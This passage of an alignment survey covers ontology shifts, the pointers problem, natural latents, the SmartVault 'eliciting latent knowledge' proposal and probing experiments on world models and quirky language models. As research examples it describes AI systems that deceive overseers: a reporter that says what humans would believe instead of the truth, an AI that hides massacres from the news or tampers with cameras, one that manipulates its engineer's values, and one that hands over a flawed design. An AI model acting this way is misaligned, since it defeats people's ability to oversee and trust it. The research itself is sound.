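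A person who wanted diamonds would presumably conclude that carbon atoms were really nuclei with six protons, surrounded by electrons, and would still want diamonds. Yudkowsky calls this step "utility rebinding" and knows of no formula for it. The engineer could write today's physics into the test, but that physics may be revised too, since people have known about quantum fields for less than a century. A real robot would probably run into the problem long before it discovered new physics, because it wouldn't model the world atom by atom. It would model an airplane as having wings for aerodynamics and as a collection of atoms for corrosion. Any improvement in how it represents diamonds could break the test.

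### Ways to find the diamonds again

One of Yudkowsky's proposals is to restrict the kinds of model the agent can use. AIXI's hypotheses are arbitrary programs, and a program might predict the camera by simulating a universe in which a civilization evolves and works out what the camera will show. To count diamonds, a test would have to find this civilization and decode its thoughts, and even that would work only if the civilization had a concept of diamond. In a causal network, every arrow means that one variable affects another, so a test can at least look for the cause of what the camera shows. But a sufficiently general network can simulate an arbitrary program, and if the world has no natural description as a network, the agent may end up with a network that simulates one.

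The engineer could also search the model by description, looking for things that contain six each of three kinds of smaller things (protons, neutrons and electrons) and bond to four similar things in a tetrahedron. These would be carbon atoms in a diamond. She could repeat the search after every revision of the model. But she would have to guess how the model represents protons and bonds, and a model that treats a crystal as a single lump represents neither. The description also has to be right, and this one is too narrow because about 1.1% of natural carbon atoms have a seventh neutron. In an ordinary diamond, the chance that an atom and its four neighbors all have six neutrons is $0.989^5$, or about 0.946, so the search would miss about 5% of the atoms.

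Another proposal defines diamonds as the causes of certain labeled pictures. It also has the distality problem, since light and camera lenses cause pictures too. Yudkowsky adds a difficulty that he names after Christiano. An advanced robot might come to believe that distant superintelligent agents are simulating many copies of it. It would then consider one of those agents the most probable cause of its pictures, and that agent could influence what the robot's goal is about by choosing what to simulate.

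When several things in the model could count as diamond, Yudkowsky thinks the robot should ask its programmers which one they meant, instead of maximizing an average over the candidates. But "programmer" is also a term from the old model, and a robot that can no longer find carbon atoms may not be able to find programmers either. People could instead inspect the model after each revision. Yudkowsky expects this to work for some systems, if their models change slowly enough for people to keep up or if the important parts of the models stay fixed.

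A commenter on the Arbital article argues that the whole problem comes from writing the test by hand. In the commenter's view, a robot that learned what a programmer is from experience could relearn the concept the same way after its model of physics changed. More likely, its beliefs about what the word refers to would adjust automatically along with its other beliefs. This seems right about words, since a robot that learned language from people could probably keep using "diamond" for the same stones under the new model. But the engineer would still have to connect the learned concept to the utility function and keep it connected. The commenter accepts that getting agents to care about things in the world is a real problem, and objects mainly to this way of describing it.

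### De Blanc's translation between models

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) had already given a formula for rebinding in very simple models. It starts with an old model, a new model and a utility function that applies only to the old one. Each model has a finite number of hidden states. For each action $x$, a table $T^x$ gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state, and a table $A$ gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The robot has the same actions and sensors in both models.

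De Blanc looks for a translation $\phi$ that turns each state of the new model into a set of probabilities over states of the old one. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states it translates into:

$$U_1(s)=\sum_{o}\phi(o\mid s)\,U_0(o)$$

He also needs a translation in the other direction, which he writes $\phi^{-1}$ although it may not be an exact inverse. With good translations, either model can do the other's work. The robot could take a state of the new model, translate it into the old one, predict the effect of an action there, translate the result back, and get nearly what the new model predicts directly. De Blanc chooses the two translations that make this quantity as small as possible:

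$$\sum_x D(T_1^x\,\|\,\phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi)+D(A_1\,\|\,A_0\phi)+\sum_x D(T_0^x\,\|\,\phi\,T_1^x\phi^{-1})+D(A_0\,\|\,A_1\phi^{-1})$$

Here $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities approximates another, added up over the states. It is zero when the two sets are identical. (The two sensor terms follow de Blanc's verbal description, because the tables in his printed versions have sizes that don't fit together.)

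De Blanc tried the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four squares and wants to stand at the right end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. A computer search, run ten times from random starting points, found several solutions that it could not improve by small steps. The best one matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, and split the new corridor's middle square almost evenly between the old corridor's two middle squares. The right end kept its utility of 1 and every other square got 0, as one would hope. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says that it would take too much computation for large models.

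A simple example can be worked by hand. Suppose the old model has two states, "diamond" with utility 1 and "zirconia" with utility 0. A heat test distinguishes them without error, and the only action is to wait, which changes nothing. The new model divides diamonds by isotope (the number of neutrons in the carbon nuclei).

| State in the new model | Heat test | Translation into the old model | New utility |
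|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon-12 diamond | Passes | Diamond | 1 |
| Carbon-14 diamond | Passes | Diamond | 1 |
| Zirconia | Fails | Zirconia | 0 |

In the other direction, "diamond" becomes a carbon-12 diamond with probability 0.5 and a carbon-14 diamond with probability 0.5. A carbon-12 diamond translated into the old model and back therefore comes out as carbon-12 only half the time, which adds 1 bit to the total. The same is true of a carbon-14 diamond. All the other terms are zero, so the total is 2 bits. A 90–10 split would give about 3.5 bits.

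This gives carbon-14 diamonds full value, but only because they give the same heat-test result as ordinary ones. A carbon-14 diamond weighs about a sixth more than an ordinary diamond of the same size, and zirconia weighs more still. Suppose the robot also has a scale that reads "light" or "heavy", and that in the new model a carbon-14 diamond always passes the heat test and always reads heavy. In the old model, the heat test is right 80% of the time and the scale 90%. An old "diamond" would produce these readings with probability $0.8\times 0.1=0.08$, and an old "zirconia" with probability $0.2\times 0.9=0.18$. De Blanc's quantity is now smaller if carbon-14 diamonds translate into zirconia, which makes them worthless. If the heat test had been right 99% of the time, the probabilities would have been 0.099 and 0.009, and the same stones would have kept a utility of 1. Their utility therefore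 depends on the accuracy of the heat test, even though the engineer wants the same thing in both cases.

Symmetry can make the choice of translation arbitrary. Suppose a sealed box contains either a diamond or a zirconia, the robot gets no readings from it, and pressing a button exchanges one stone for the other. The new model also has two states, alpha and beta, and the button switches between them. Translating alpha into "diamond" makes every term of the formula zero, but so does translating it into "zirconia". If alpha is actually the diamond state, the second translation would make the robot keep the zirconia in the box. Putnam's reinterpretation of "diamond" as the Moon works in a similar way. A label on alpha might help, but de Blanc requires the translation to depend only on the structure of the models, not on the states' names.

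### What decision theorists know about growing awareness

Decision theorists have studied a related change, which they call growing awareness, in which an agent recognizes possibilities that were missing from its list. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for probabilities in *Reverse Bayesianism* (2013). When new possibilities appear, the old ones give up probability in proportion, so that for any two old possibilities $s$ and $t$

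$$\frac{P_{\text{new}}(s)}{P_{\text{new}}(t)}=\frac{P_{\text{old}}(s)}{P_{\text{old}}(t)}$$

Suppose a jeweler thinks a stone is diamond with probability 0.6 and zirconia with probability 0.4. She then hears of moissanite, another crystal that resembles diamond, and gives it probability 0.2. Her other probabilities fall to 0.48 and 0.32, still in the ratio 3 to 2.

The philosophers Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson object in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021) that becoming aware of a new possibility can change the relative likelihood of the old ones. For instance, a buyer might think that a man selling a large diamond very cheaply is more likely to have stolen it than to own it. Then it occurs to her that an owner might urgently need cash for a hospital bill. She has learned nothing new about the man, but theft should now seem less likely compared with ownership.

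This work helps the robot less with utilities. In Karni and Vierø's theory, the jeweler keeps her preferences among gambles on the old outcomes, so learning about moissanite doesn't change her utilities for diamond and zirconia. The utility of moissanite comes from how she ranks gambles that include it. That is reasonable for a jeweler, who can look at the new stone and decide how much she likes it, but the robot has only its old utility function, which doesn't cover the new states.

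Jeffrey's averaging formula adds a constraint when an old outcome splits. Suppose "diamond" had desirability 1, and the robot now thinks that a diamond has a 10% chance of being carbon-14. If "diamond" is to keep its desirability, then

$$0.9\,u_{12}+0.1\,u_{14}=1$$

The robot could value both kinds at 1, or it could value carbon-12 diamonds at about 1.11 and carbon-14 diamonds at 0. Either choice preserves the old value of "diamond", so consistency with the robot's earlier preferences doesn't determine which to use.

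### Natural latents

If repairing a goal after the model changes is this hard, the engineer might prefer to define the goal in terms that any good model will contain. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, look for such terms. They start from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's famous point that two models can make the same predictions with completely different inner structures. But in practice, minds seem to agree on many concepts. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must already have narrowed down what it could mean. Separately trained neural networks also often develop similar inner representations.

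Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each explains the connection between them with a latent variable, a quantity that neither observes directly. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be certain that her latent variable $\Lambda$ is a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses. They use two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once the value of $\Lambda$ is known, neither observation gives any further information about the other, so $P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda)$.
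- **Redundancy:** either observation alone is enough to work out $\Lambda$, so $H(\Lambda\mid X_1)=H(\Lambda\mid X_2)=0$, where $H$ is the remaining uncertainty in bits.

A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas in a closed container is approximately a natural latent. A small portion of the gas is enough to estimate the temperature accurately, and given the temperature, the molecules in one portion give almost no information about those in a distant portion.

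Wentworth and Lorell prove that any variable that satisfies mediation determines any variable that satisfies redundancy. The mediating variable carries all the information that the two observations share, and a redundant variable contains only shared information. So if Alice's variable is a natural latent and Bob's satisfies mediation, Bob's determines hers. Conversely, if Alice's variable is to be a function of Bob's whichever mediating variable he uses, hers must satisfy redundancy. Bob could use $X_1$ itself, since it trivially accounts for everything it shares with $X_2$, or he could use $X_2$. Alice must therefore be able to recover her variable from either observation alone, which is the redundancy condition.

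The theorem still holds approximately when its conditions are only approximately met. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes the median result, and does the same with another 1,000 flips. Someone who sees only the second batch can nearly always tell the median of the first, with 0.058 bits of uncertainty left on average. The theorem then guarantees that someone who knew the coin's bias would have at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that median.

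Suppose a clear stone is cut in half, and the two observations are detailed physical examinations of the halves. "Diamond" meets the redundancy condition, because either half shows how its atoms bond, which is enough to tell whether the stone is a diamond. It fails the mediation condition, because the halves of a diamond also have planes of atoms that run in the same directions and contain similar impurities. A natural latent for this stone would have to include these details too.

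But the first theorem requires only that "diamond" be redundant. Suppose the robot's new model uses quantum fields and contains a variable that accounts for everything the two halves of the stone share. That variable must determine whether the stone is a diamond. If examining either half leaves 0.01 bits of doubt, knowing the variable leaves at most 0.02. This partly answers the worry that a new model might contain no trace of diamonds.

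The engineer still has to find the function that maps the robot's variable to "diamond", because the theorem proves only that one exists. As Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge, agents that want to communicate have to work out which words go with which latents. The theorem also covers only observations that the old and new models predict in the same way, and its result depends on which observations the engineer picks. If she uses two photographs of the stone, its sparkle may be redundant, but "diamond" isn't, since zirconia could have produced either picture. If the stone is diamond at one end and graphite at the other, she can't tell from either half alone what the whole is made of.

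### Later results on shared variables

Real variables are often noisy, so Wentworth and Lorell also asked whether an approximate natural latent with some randomness always has a close counterpart that is an exact function of the observations. They announced a proof in 2025, but Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found an error in it. Lorell (2026) gives a new proof in *Redux*, which he developed with the help of language models and checked in Lean, a programming language for verifying proofs. It shows that such a function always exists and that its total error is at most 1,771 times the original error.

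Readers working with language models soon lowered this constant to 96, and one of them reported a proof that it can't be lower than 1.948. The size of the constant matters for the diamond test because the answer to a yes-or-no question contains at most 1 bit. If the original error is 0.01 bits, a constant of 96 allows an error of 0.96 bits, which guarantees almost nothing, while a constant of 2 allows only 0.02 bits. Lorell expects the true value to be between 2 and 5.

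Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, applies to models with many latent variables at different levels. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) illustrates it with 36 points that form four clusters in two groups. A good model has a variable for the center of each cluster and another for the center of each group. Roughly, a model scores well if, for every set of observations, the variables that affect the set contain little information beyond what is in the set itself. If two models score perfectly, each variable in one, taken together with the broader variables above it, is a function of its counterparts in the other. Gillen and Chiang show that agreement between natural latents is a special case.

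Perfect scores are rare, and *Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) gives a case in which variables don't match one to one. Two people might model the same random walk by dividing it into shorter and shorter stretches, but at different points. A few variables in one model then jointly determine each variable in the other. If "diamond" behaves like this, a test that looks for a single diamond variable could fail even though a small group of variables contains the information about diamonds.

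Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, prove that a particular method of training neural networks recovers the hidden variables of certain simple worlds, up to a linear transformation. Among those worlds, the guarantee holds only if the hidden variables have a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, which seems unlikely for the number of diamonds in a mine. Zheng et al. (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, assume less about the form of the hidden concepts but require enough diversity among the classes of examples. A robot that has never seen zirconia, for instance, may not have learned to exclude it, a problem similar to the one Fodor raised against Dretske.

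### Whether unforeseen cases have a right answer

Even with a perfect translation, it isn't clear whether the engineer's concept of diamond includes stones made of carbon-14. Carbon-14 forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon, but its nuclei are heavier and radioactive. If she formed the goal before anyone knew about neutrons, she never decided whether such stones count.

On Kripke and Putnam's view of reference, there may still be a fact about which atoms count as carbon, because chemists discovered that having six protons makes an atom carbon. The robot could make the same discovery. But early samples of carbon, like early samples of water, shared more than one property. Nearly all the atoms in the carbon samples had six protons, and nearly all had fewer than eight neutrons. Chemists classify atoms by protons because protons determine how atoms bond, which is what chemists mostly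 care about. Someone who wanted diamonds for a wedding ring might care more about whether the atoms are radioactive, which depends on how many neutrons they have.

Friedrich Waismann argued in *Verifiability* (1945) that most ordinary concepts leave some cases undecided, a feature he called "open texture". He asked what people would say about a substance that passed every chemical test for gold but emitted a new kind of radiation. He thought that earlier use of the word "gold" had not settled whether such a substance was gold, and that no definition could anticipate every such case.

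Yudkowsky likewise treats the question as partly about values. In the Arbital article, he compares it to asking whether chimpanzees are persons. Someone may know everything about a chimpanzee's brain, including its smaller frontal cortex and its lack of recursive language, and still have to decide how much to care about the chimpanzee. Redefining "person" in terms of parts of the brain would make that decision implicitly. A formula like de Blanc's would also make such a decision implicitly, and in the example of the scale, the decision depended on the error rate of a heat test.

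Constantin (2015), in *What's a good ontology?*, goes further and writes that "goals themselves are relative to ontology", so an agent has to build each new ontology on the one before. If that is right, the robot has no fixed target to recover after it learns nuclear physics, and the best it can do is change its goal as little as possible. This is hard to accept for ordinary diamonds, because almost anyone would say that a robot that stopped valuing them because they contain protons had made a mistake. It is easier to accept for carbon-14, where two engineers with identical histories might reasonably disagree about whether it counts.

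The disagreement affects how the robot should treat its uncertainty. Suppose it can make either 100 carbon-14 diamonds or 60 carbon-12 diamonds, and it assigns probability 0.7 to carbon-14 stones counting as diamonds. If it has to guess, it makes the carbon-14 stones and expects 70 diamonds. If it can ask the engineer first, it expects $0.7\times 100+0.3\times 60=88$, so asking gains 18 diamonds on average. This calculation assumes that there is already an answer for her to report. If she has never thought about radioactive diamonds, she will have to decide when the robot asks, and her decision may depend on whether it describes the stones as "heavier" or as "radioactive".

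## Goals that depend on hidden variables in another mind's model

When the engineer tells the robot whether carbon-14 stones count as diamonds, she answers in terms of her own model of the world. A robot that could safely carry its goal from an old model to a new one would still have to get that goal from her, and her model may contain variables that the robot's model lacks. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth (2020) called this the main conceptual barrier to building AI systems that do what people want. He uses the word "pointers" because people feel that their concepts point at real things, but it is hard to say what those things are. His later work with Lorell on natural latents addresses part of the problem.

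### Valuing what nobody will observe

Suppose someone pays a company to engrave her name on a plaque and launch it out of the solar system. If the company leaves her name off, she will never find out, but she still won't have got what she wanted. Wentworth uses this example to show that people can care about things they can never check, even in hindsight.

Expected utility theory allows for this. Let $X=(X_1,\dots,X_n)$ be the variables in her world model, most of them latent, and let $o$ be what she has observed. She picks the act $a$ that maximizes

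$$\mathbb{E}[u(X)\mid o,a]$$

where the expectation comes from her own model. The formula needs only an estimate of $u(X)$, so she can use it without ever learning the true value.

She doesn't need to calculate $u$ in full either. Suppose her utility is a sum $\sum_i f_i(X_i)$ with one term for each person she cares about, and a decision affects only $X_3$. To compare her options, she only needs to work out $f_3$. She can therefore value the happiness of a stranger in Mumbai without ever thinking about him. But if none of her actions affect him, an AI that learns her goals from her choices will miss the term for his happiness.

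The pointers problem is to find which functions of which variables, in the world or in another agent's model, correspond to the latent variables in an agent's own model. Solving it also requires defining "correspond". Some concepts seem easy to match. An alien studying Earth would probably notice trees, since examining one tree tells it a lot about others. The concept of a perpetual motion machine probably has no counterpart in the world.

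So an AI trying to help her will inherit her mistakes if it plans with her model, but if it uses a better model of its own, the variables in her utility function may not exist in that model.

### An atrocity that the pictures do not show

One way to learn what she wants is to show her pictures from possible worlds and ask her to rank them. Wentworth imagines that a genocide is taking place in one of these worlds and that nothing in the pictures draws her attention to it.

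Suppose each destroyed village has a utility of −1. The pictures include news broadcasts. When she sees no sign of an atrocity, she assumes that 0.1 villages have been destroyed on average.

| World | Actual utility | Her estimate from the pictures |
|---|---|---|
| No village destroyed | 0 | −0.1 |
| One village destroyed, and the news shows the graves | −1 | −1 |
| Ten villages destroyed, and no journalist gets in | −10 | −0.1 |

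An AI that maximizes a person's estimate of how peaceful the world is prefers ten hidden massacres to one that reaches the news, and it is indifferent between ten hidden massacres and peace. It will keep journalists out if that is easier than keeping the peace.

The AI maximizes $\hat u(o)=\mathbb{E}[u(X)\mid o]$, her expected utility given the pictures $o$, but she wants it to raise $u(X)$. Her guess of 0.1 villages is reasonable when the pictures reach her in the ordinary way, because a lack of bad news is then some evidence of peace. A lack of bad news is no longer evidence of peace once the AI chooses worlds by how their pictures look.

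She could rank the AI's possible acts instead of the pictures. This would work if she could predict all the effects of each act, but in practice she can't trace them all, and she may predict some of them wrongly. Some acts may not fit into her model at all, just as plans for genetic engineering wouldn't fit into a medieval farmer's model.

### Demski's five problems

Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, separates five problems that readers of Wentworth's essay had tended to run together.

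| Problem | How it arises for the engineer and her robot |
|---|---|
| Amplified values | She can't examine a whole plan, so the robot needs some account of what she would think if she could |
| Compressed pointers | She can't write down everything she values, so she needs a short instruction that leads the robot to learn it |
| Identifiability | Her behavior fits many different goals |
| Ontology mismatch | Her goal uses variables that the robot's model lacks |
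| Wireheading and manipulation | The robot may change what she values to something easier to provide |

Wentworth's essay is mainly about ontology mismatch. On identifiability, Demski cites a result by Stuart Armstrong that poses a harder problem than the rival readings of the donor and her well. Simplicity favored the natural reading of the donor, but it no longer does if the interpreter must also work out how irrational she is, because "she wants wells and pursues them sensibly" is about as simple as "she hates wells and always does the opposite of what would serve her".

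A robot can still manipulate the engineer even after the other problems are solved. Scoring predicted worlds stops the robot from gaining by tampering with its own reward, but it doesn't stop the robot from changing what she values. One proposal is that the robot should serve only what she values at this moment, before it can have influenced her. Its goal then changes whenever her values do, so the robot is as inconsistent over time as she is.

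Demski illustrates ontology mismatch with the example of depression. People often talk about depression as a single hidden condition that causes various symptoms, but many psychologists think it is a set of symptoms that reinforce one another. Suppose people couldn't grasp the psychologists' view, and an AI had variables for all the symptoms and their links but none for depression. The AI ought to be able to help people more effectively than they could help themselves. It should not try to convince them that depression is cured, and it would do badly if it just adopted their cruder model.

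Wentworth treats this as a problem of translating between two models. Demski objects that there may be no good translation, and that a person has no particular reason to want the best of a bad lot. He prefers to start from what she believes about the AI. She might trust a brilliant psychiatrist to recognize depression better than she can herself, even though depression is a variable in her own model. Suppose she thinks that her own yes-or-no judgments are right 80% of the time and the psychiatrist's 95%, with independent errors. When they disagree, the probability that the psychiatrist is right is

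$$\frac{0.95\times 0.2}{0.95\times 0.2+0.05\times 0.8}\approx 0.83$$

so she should defer. On Demski's proposal, an AI should use models that people believe track the things they care about. What matters is that she expects the AI's estimate to agree with the truth. If the AI only had to agree with her own estimate, it could succeed by fooling her.

### Learning that there are no ghosts

Some latent variables correspond to nothing in the world. Wentworth asks what an AI should do for someone who values the happiness of ghosts. She wants the ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are, but there are no ghosts. At first this looks harmless, since nonexistent ghosts can't be unhappy.

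Demski gives a harder version of the case, in which a woman tries to please the ghosts of her ancestors, as does nearly everyone she knows. She appeals to the ghosts to explain why people should be honest, work hard and not murder their relatives. Then she learns that the ghosts don't exist. She might keep all her values and drop the explanation. She might drop every value she justified by the ghosts and be left with pleasure, beauty and dancing. Or she might ask of each value whether she would have held it anyway.

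An AI might be able to predict which of these she would do. But she may not trust her first reaction, and may want to think carefully before anyone treats it as her real view. In that case, even an accurate prediction of that reaction isn't enough for the AI to know what to do for her.

One reader replied that few of anyone's values depend on a variable for ghosts. If that variable drops out of a person's model, her love for her family still influences her. This seems right about most people, whose reasons for not murdering their relatives are more basic than the explanation they give. Another reader pointed out that someone who lights incense for the ghosts may also do so to fit in with her neighbors, or because she likes the smell. These replies make the ghost case less alarming, but neither provides a way to decide which values should survive.

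A later review of Wentworth's essay argues that the difficulty comes from giving the person a fixed, mistaken model, when real people learn. It proposes that she starts with a loose model of the things she cares about, which leaves many probabilities open. Every detailed hypothesis she might come to believe includes a map $\iota$ from its own states to the states of the loose model. If $r$ gives the utility of the loose states, the utility of a detailed state $s$ is

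$$u(s)=r(\iota(s))$$

Suppose the loose model has just two states, "diamond in the vault" and "no diamond in the vault". A hypothesis about atoms maps each arrangement of atoms to one of these states, and a hypothesis about quantum fields does the same for fields. Her utility function then applies to both hypotheses. The drawbacks are that the loose model can never change and that every hypothesis needs a map before she can consider it. If "the ancestors are pleased" is a state in the loose model, even a hypothesis without ghosts needs a rule for when that state holds.

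The review also discusses Demski's point that an AI should start from the person's prior beliefs as well as her utility function, so that she has reason to run it. This raises the question of how an AI with her beliefs and goals could have any advantage over her. The suggested answer is that it has different ways of observing and acting, including access to a computer that lets it consider hypotheses she couldn't.

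### Whether understanding words is enough

Another objection is that an advanced AI will understand English, and if it knows what people mean by "diamond", it has already matched its own variables with theirs. Wentworth answers that the AI has to do what people mean as well as know it. Suppose someone has trained an AI to get her to press a button as often as possible, and she promises to press it in return for the design of a fusion power generator. The AI may understand the request perfectly and still give her a design with a flaw that she won't notice until she has pressed the button.

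The objector accepted this but called it a problem of motivation, separate from finding the right variables. Training an AI to attach a goal to the right variable is indeed a separate problem, but finding that variable is also less certain than the objection assumes. An AI's concept of a fusion generator might leave out the safety features that a person takes for granted, although both use the same words.

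### The diamond in the SmartVault

If an AI has a variable for the diamond, people might ask it where the diamond is. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) examine whether people could train the AI to answer honestly. They imagine the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond from thieves. The machinery is too complicated for people to operate, so an AI runs it. Part of the AI is a predictor, which takes the pictures so far from a camera in the vault and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge whether the predicted video looks good, and the AI searches for actions whose predicted videos they would approve.

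In some of these acts, the security system itself may replace the diamond with a fake or put a picture in front of the camera. The video will look fine, but the predictor presumably had to represent the tampering somewhere to predict the video correctly. Adding more cameras would help protect the diamond from such tampering.

The proposal is to add a second output, called a reporter, to the predictor's network. The reporter would answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People would train it on cases where they are sure of the answer and hope that it also answers honestly when they are not sure.

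Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. A direct translator looks up the answer in the predictor's variables. For instance, if the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space, the translator finds the point that contains the diamond and reports "in the vault" or "in a robber's bag". A human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would believe, and reports that.

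| What happens in the vault | Predicted video | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doors stay locked | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief carries the diamond off in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it and holds a crumpled photograph in front of the camera | An obvious photograph | No | No |
| A thief takes it and leaves a perfect fake | What looks like the diamond | No | Yes |

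People can label the first three cases with confidence, and both reporters answer them correctly. The reporters differ only in the fourth case, where people don't know the right answer, so they have the same error on the training data, which gives no basis for choosing the honest one. If people make labeling mistakes, the dishonest reporter can have the lower error. For example, if people mislabel five of 1,000 cases, the translator disagrees with those five labels, while a perfect simulator of those people agrees with all 1,000.

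The same ambiguity appears in Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument about reward, where "the number of diamonds" and "the number in front of the camera" both fitted every honest reward. An engineer who relies on Demski's proposal also faces it, because her evidence that an AI tracks the truth comes from cases she can check.

### Proposed repairs and their counterexamples

Better labels might distinguish the two reporters. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool the observers, and then label the result herself. Suppose people could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software, and she exploits number 9. An observer who thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 sees no sign of tampering, so a reporter that imitates this observer gets the answer wrong. But a reporter could instead imitate a tireless observer who checks all 100. That reporter would match her labels and still miss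 an attack based on physics that no human knows.

AI assistants could teach people some of that physics, but training may find predictive methods faster than any assistant can explain them. People could also adopt the predictor's own model, but it might not contain anything they recognize as a diamond.

The alternative is to penalize the human simulator for how it works. It has to contain a model of a person, while the translator needs only a kind of dictionary, so a penalty on complexity might favor the translator. However, the dictionary gets longer as the predictor gets more complex, while the model of a person stays the same size. If the predictor represents the world as quantum fields, the definition of "diamond" in its terms could be longer than the model of a person. Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about a penalty on computing time, because the translator can reuse work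 that the predictor has already done. This penalty fails if the training questions are so easy that simulating a person takes little computation.

Another idea is to penalize reporters whose answers depend on the predicted video, since a translator can find the diamond earlier in the calculation. A bad reporter could get around this by answering "yes" as soon as the calculation shows that either the diamond will be there or people will believe it is. If a thief has already tampered with the camera but has not yet decided whether to steal the diamond, this reporter answers "yes".

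Christiano and colleagues reject a strategy as soon as they find one plausible case in which it fails, however unlikely that case is. Their counterexamples therefore show only that none of these strategies is guaranteed to produce an honest reporter. Experiments would be needed to find out whether ordinary training usually produces a human simulator.

### Whether good predictions require a good map

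The SmartVault story depends on the assumption that a predictor that predicts the video correctly has a usable variable for the diamond. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested a similar assumption with taxi rides in Manhattan, where the real map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They turned rides into lists of directions, such as "east, north", and trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict the next turn. They trained one model on shortest routes, one on shortest routes on a map with distances altered to imitate traffic, and one on random walks.

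All three did well on the usual tests. Nearly every predicted turn was legal, and between 96% and 99% of complete routes were valid. The researchers also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to identify the current intersection from a network's inner activations, and it was usually right.

But legal moves are weak evidence of a map. Suppose two players drop disks into seven columns until every column is full. A program that picks columns at random knows nothing about the board, yet if each column holds 1,000 disks, it can make a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Vafa and colleagues therefore added two tests:

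- **Compression:** if two routes lead to the same intersection with the same destination, the model should allow the same continuations after both.
- **Distinction:** if two routes lead to different states, the model should recognize the continuations that are legal from one but not the other.

| Training routes | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction (share of real differences found) |
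|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest routes with altered distances | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| The true map | – | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Even the random-walk model treated two routes to the same place differently half the time. The map the researchers drew from its routes contained streets with impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Random errors alone can't explain this, because a map drawn from correct routes with errors added at the same rate looked much more like Manhattan.

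The researchers counted a model as allowing a turn if it gave the turn a probability above 1%, so small mistakes could make it fail the compression test. But the failures had practical effects. The researchers forced detours by sometimes replacing a model's chosen turn with the legal turn it ranked lowest. For the model trained on altered distances, the share of valid routes fell from 96% to 64% with a 1% chance of a detour at each step, and to 4% with a 10% chance. The random-walk model was much more robust, and still produced valid routes 97% of the time when random legal turns replaced half of its own.

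Language models of the time had similar trouble with a puzzle about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle, but when two sets of clues allowed the same seating arrangements, it treated them alike only 21% of the time. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, so the figure is out of date, but any system can be tested for the gap between solving a task and having a coherent model of it.

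A variable that people can read out of a predictor may not be the one that the predictor relies on, which is a risk for anyone who wants to find a diamond variable this way. In the random-walk model, a probe could find the location 99% of the time, but the model still didn't treat that location consistently.

### Reading the truth out of quirky models

A model may represent a fact but give a false answer about it. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built such models to see whether a probe could recover the truth. They made 12 sets of true-or-false questions and trained eight language models separately on each set, producing 96 "quirky" models. A quirky model answers correctly when the name Alice appears in the question and makes a systematic error when the name is Bob. In the addition set, for example, when the name is Bob,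 the model accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so it accepts 13 + 25 = 48 and rejects 13 + 25 = 38.

The researchers trained linear probes on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest. They scored each probe by the chance that it rates a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfection scores 1. A probe trained to follow Bob's errors scored 0.53 on average, and one trained on Alice's correct answers scored 0.87 on her own hard questions. The best method scored 0.79, which recovers about three quarters of the gap:

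$$\frac{0.79-0.53}{0.87-0.53}\approx 0.76$$

When the questions were no harder than those in training, it recovered 89%.

These probes could have gone wrong in much the same way as a reporter. In Alice's questions, the correct answer and the model's output are the same, so the training data doesn't determine which one the probe learns to find. But probes on the middle layers mostly followed the correct answer, while probes on later layers sometimes followed the output. This is good evidence that training can favor the correct answer even when the data fits both.

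The experiment is weaker evidence about the SmartVault because it separates the truth from the model's own output, but not from what a careful person would believe, since people already know the answers. The results were also sensitive to wording. When Mallen and colleagues phrased the questions for one model in many different styles, the average recovery across methods fell from 63% to 41%. Contrast-consistent search needs no labels because it looks for a probe that gives a statement and its negation probabilities adding up to one. It recovered only 15% when they trained it on all the questions.

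An alarm that flags unusual cases may be easier to build than an honest reporter. The researchers recorded the probes' outputs on Alice's easy questions and flagged any question that produced an unusual pattern. The best version distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of 0.95, without having seen any examples from Bob. In the vault, such an alarm would flag plans that put the predictor in an unfamiliar state, though it might also flag harmless new plans.

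### Probes and decoders since 2025

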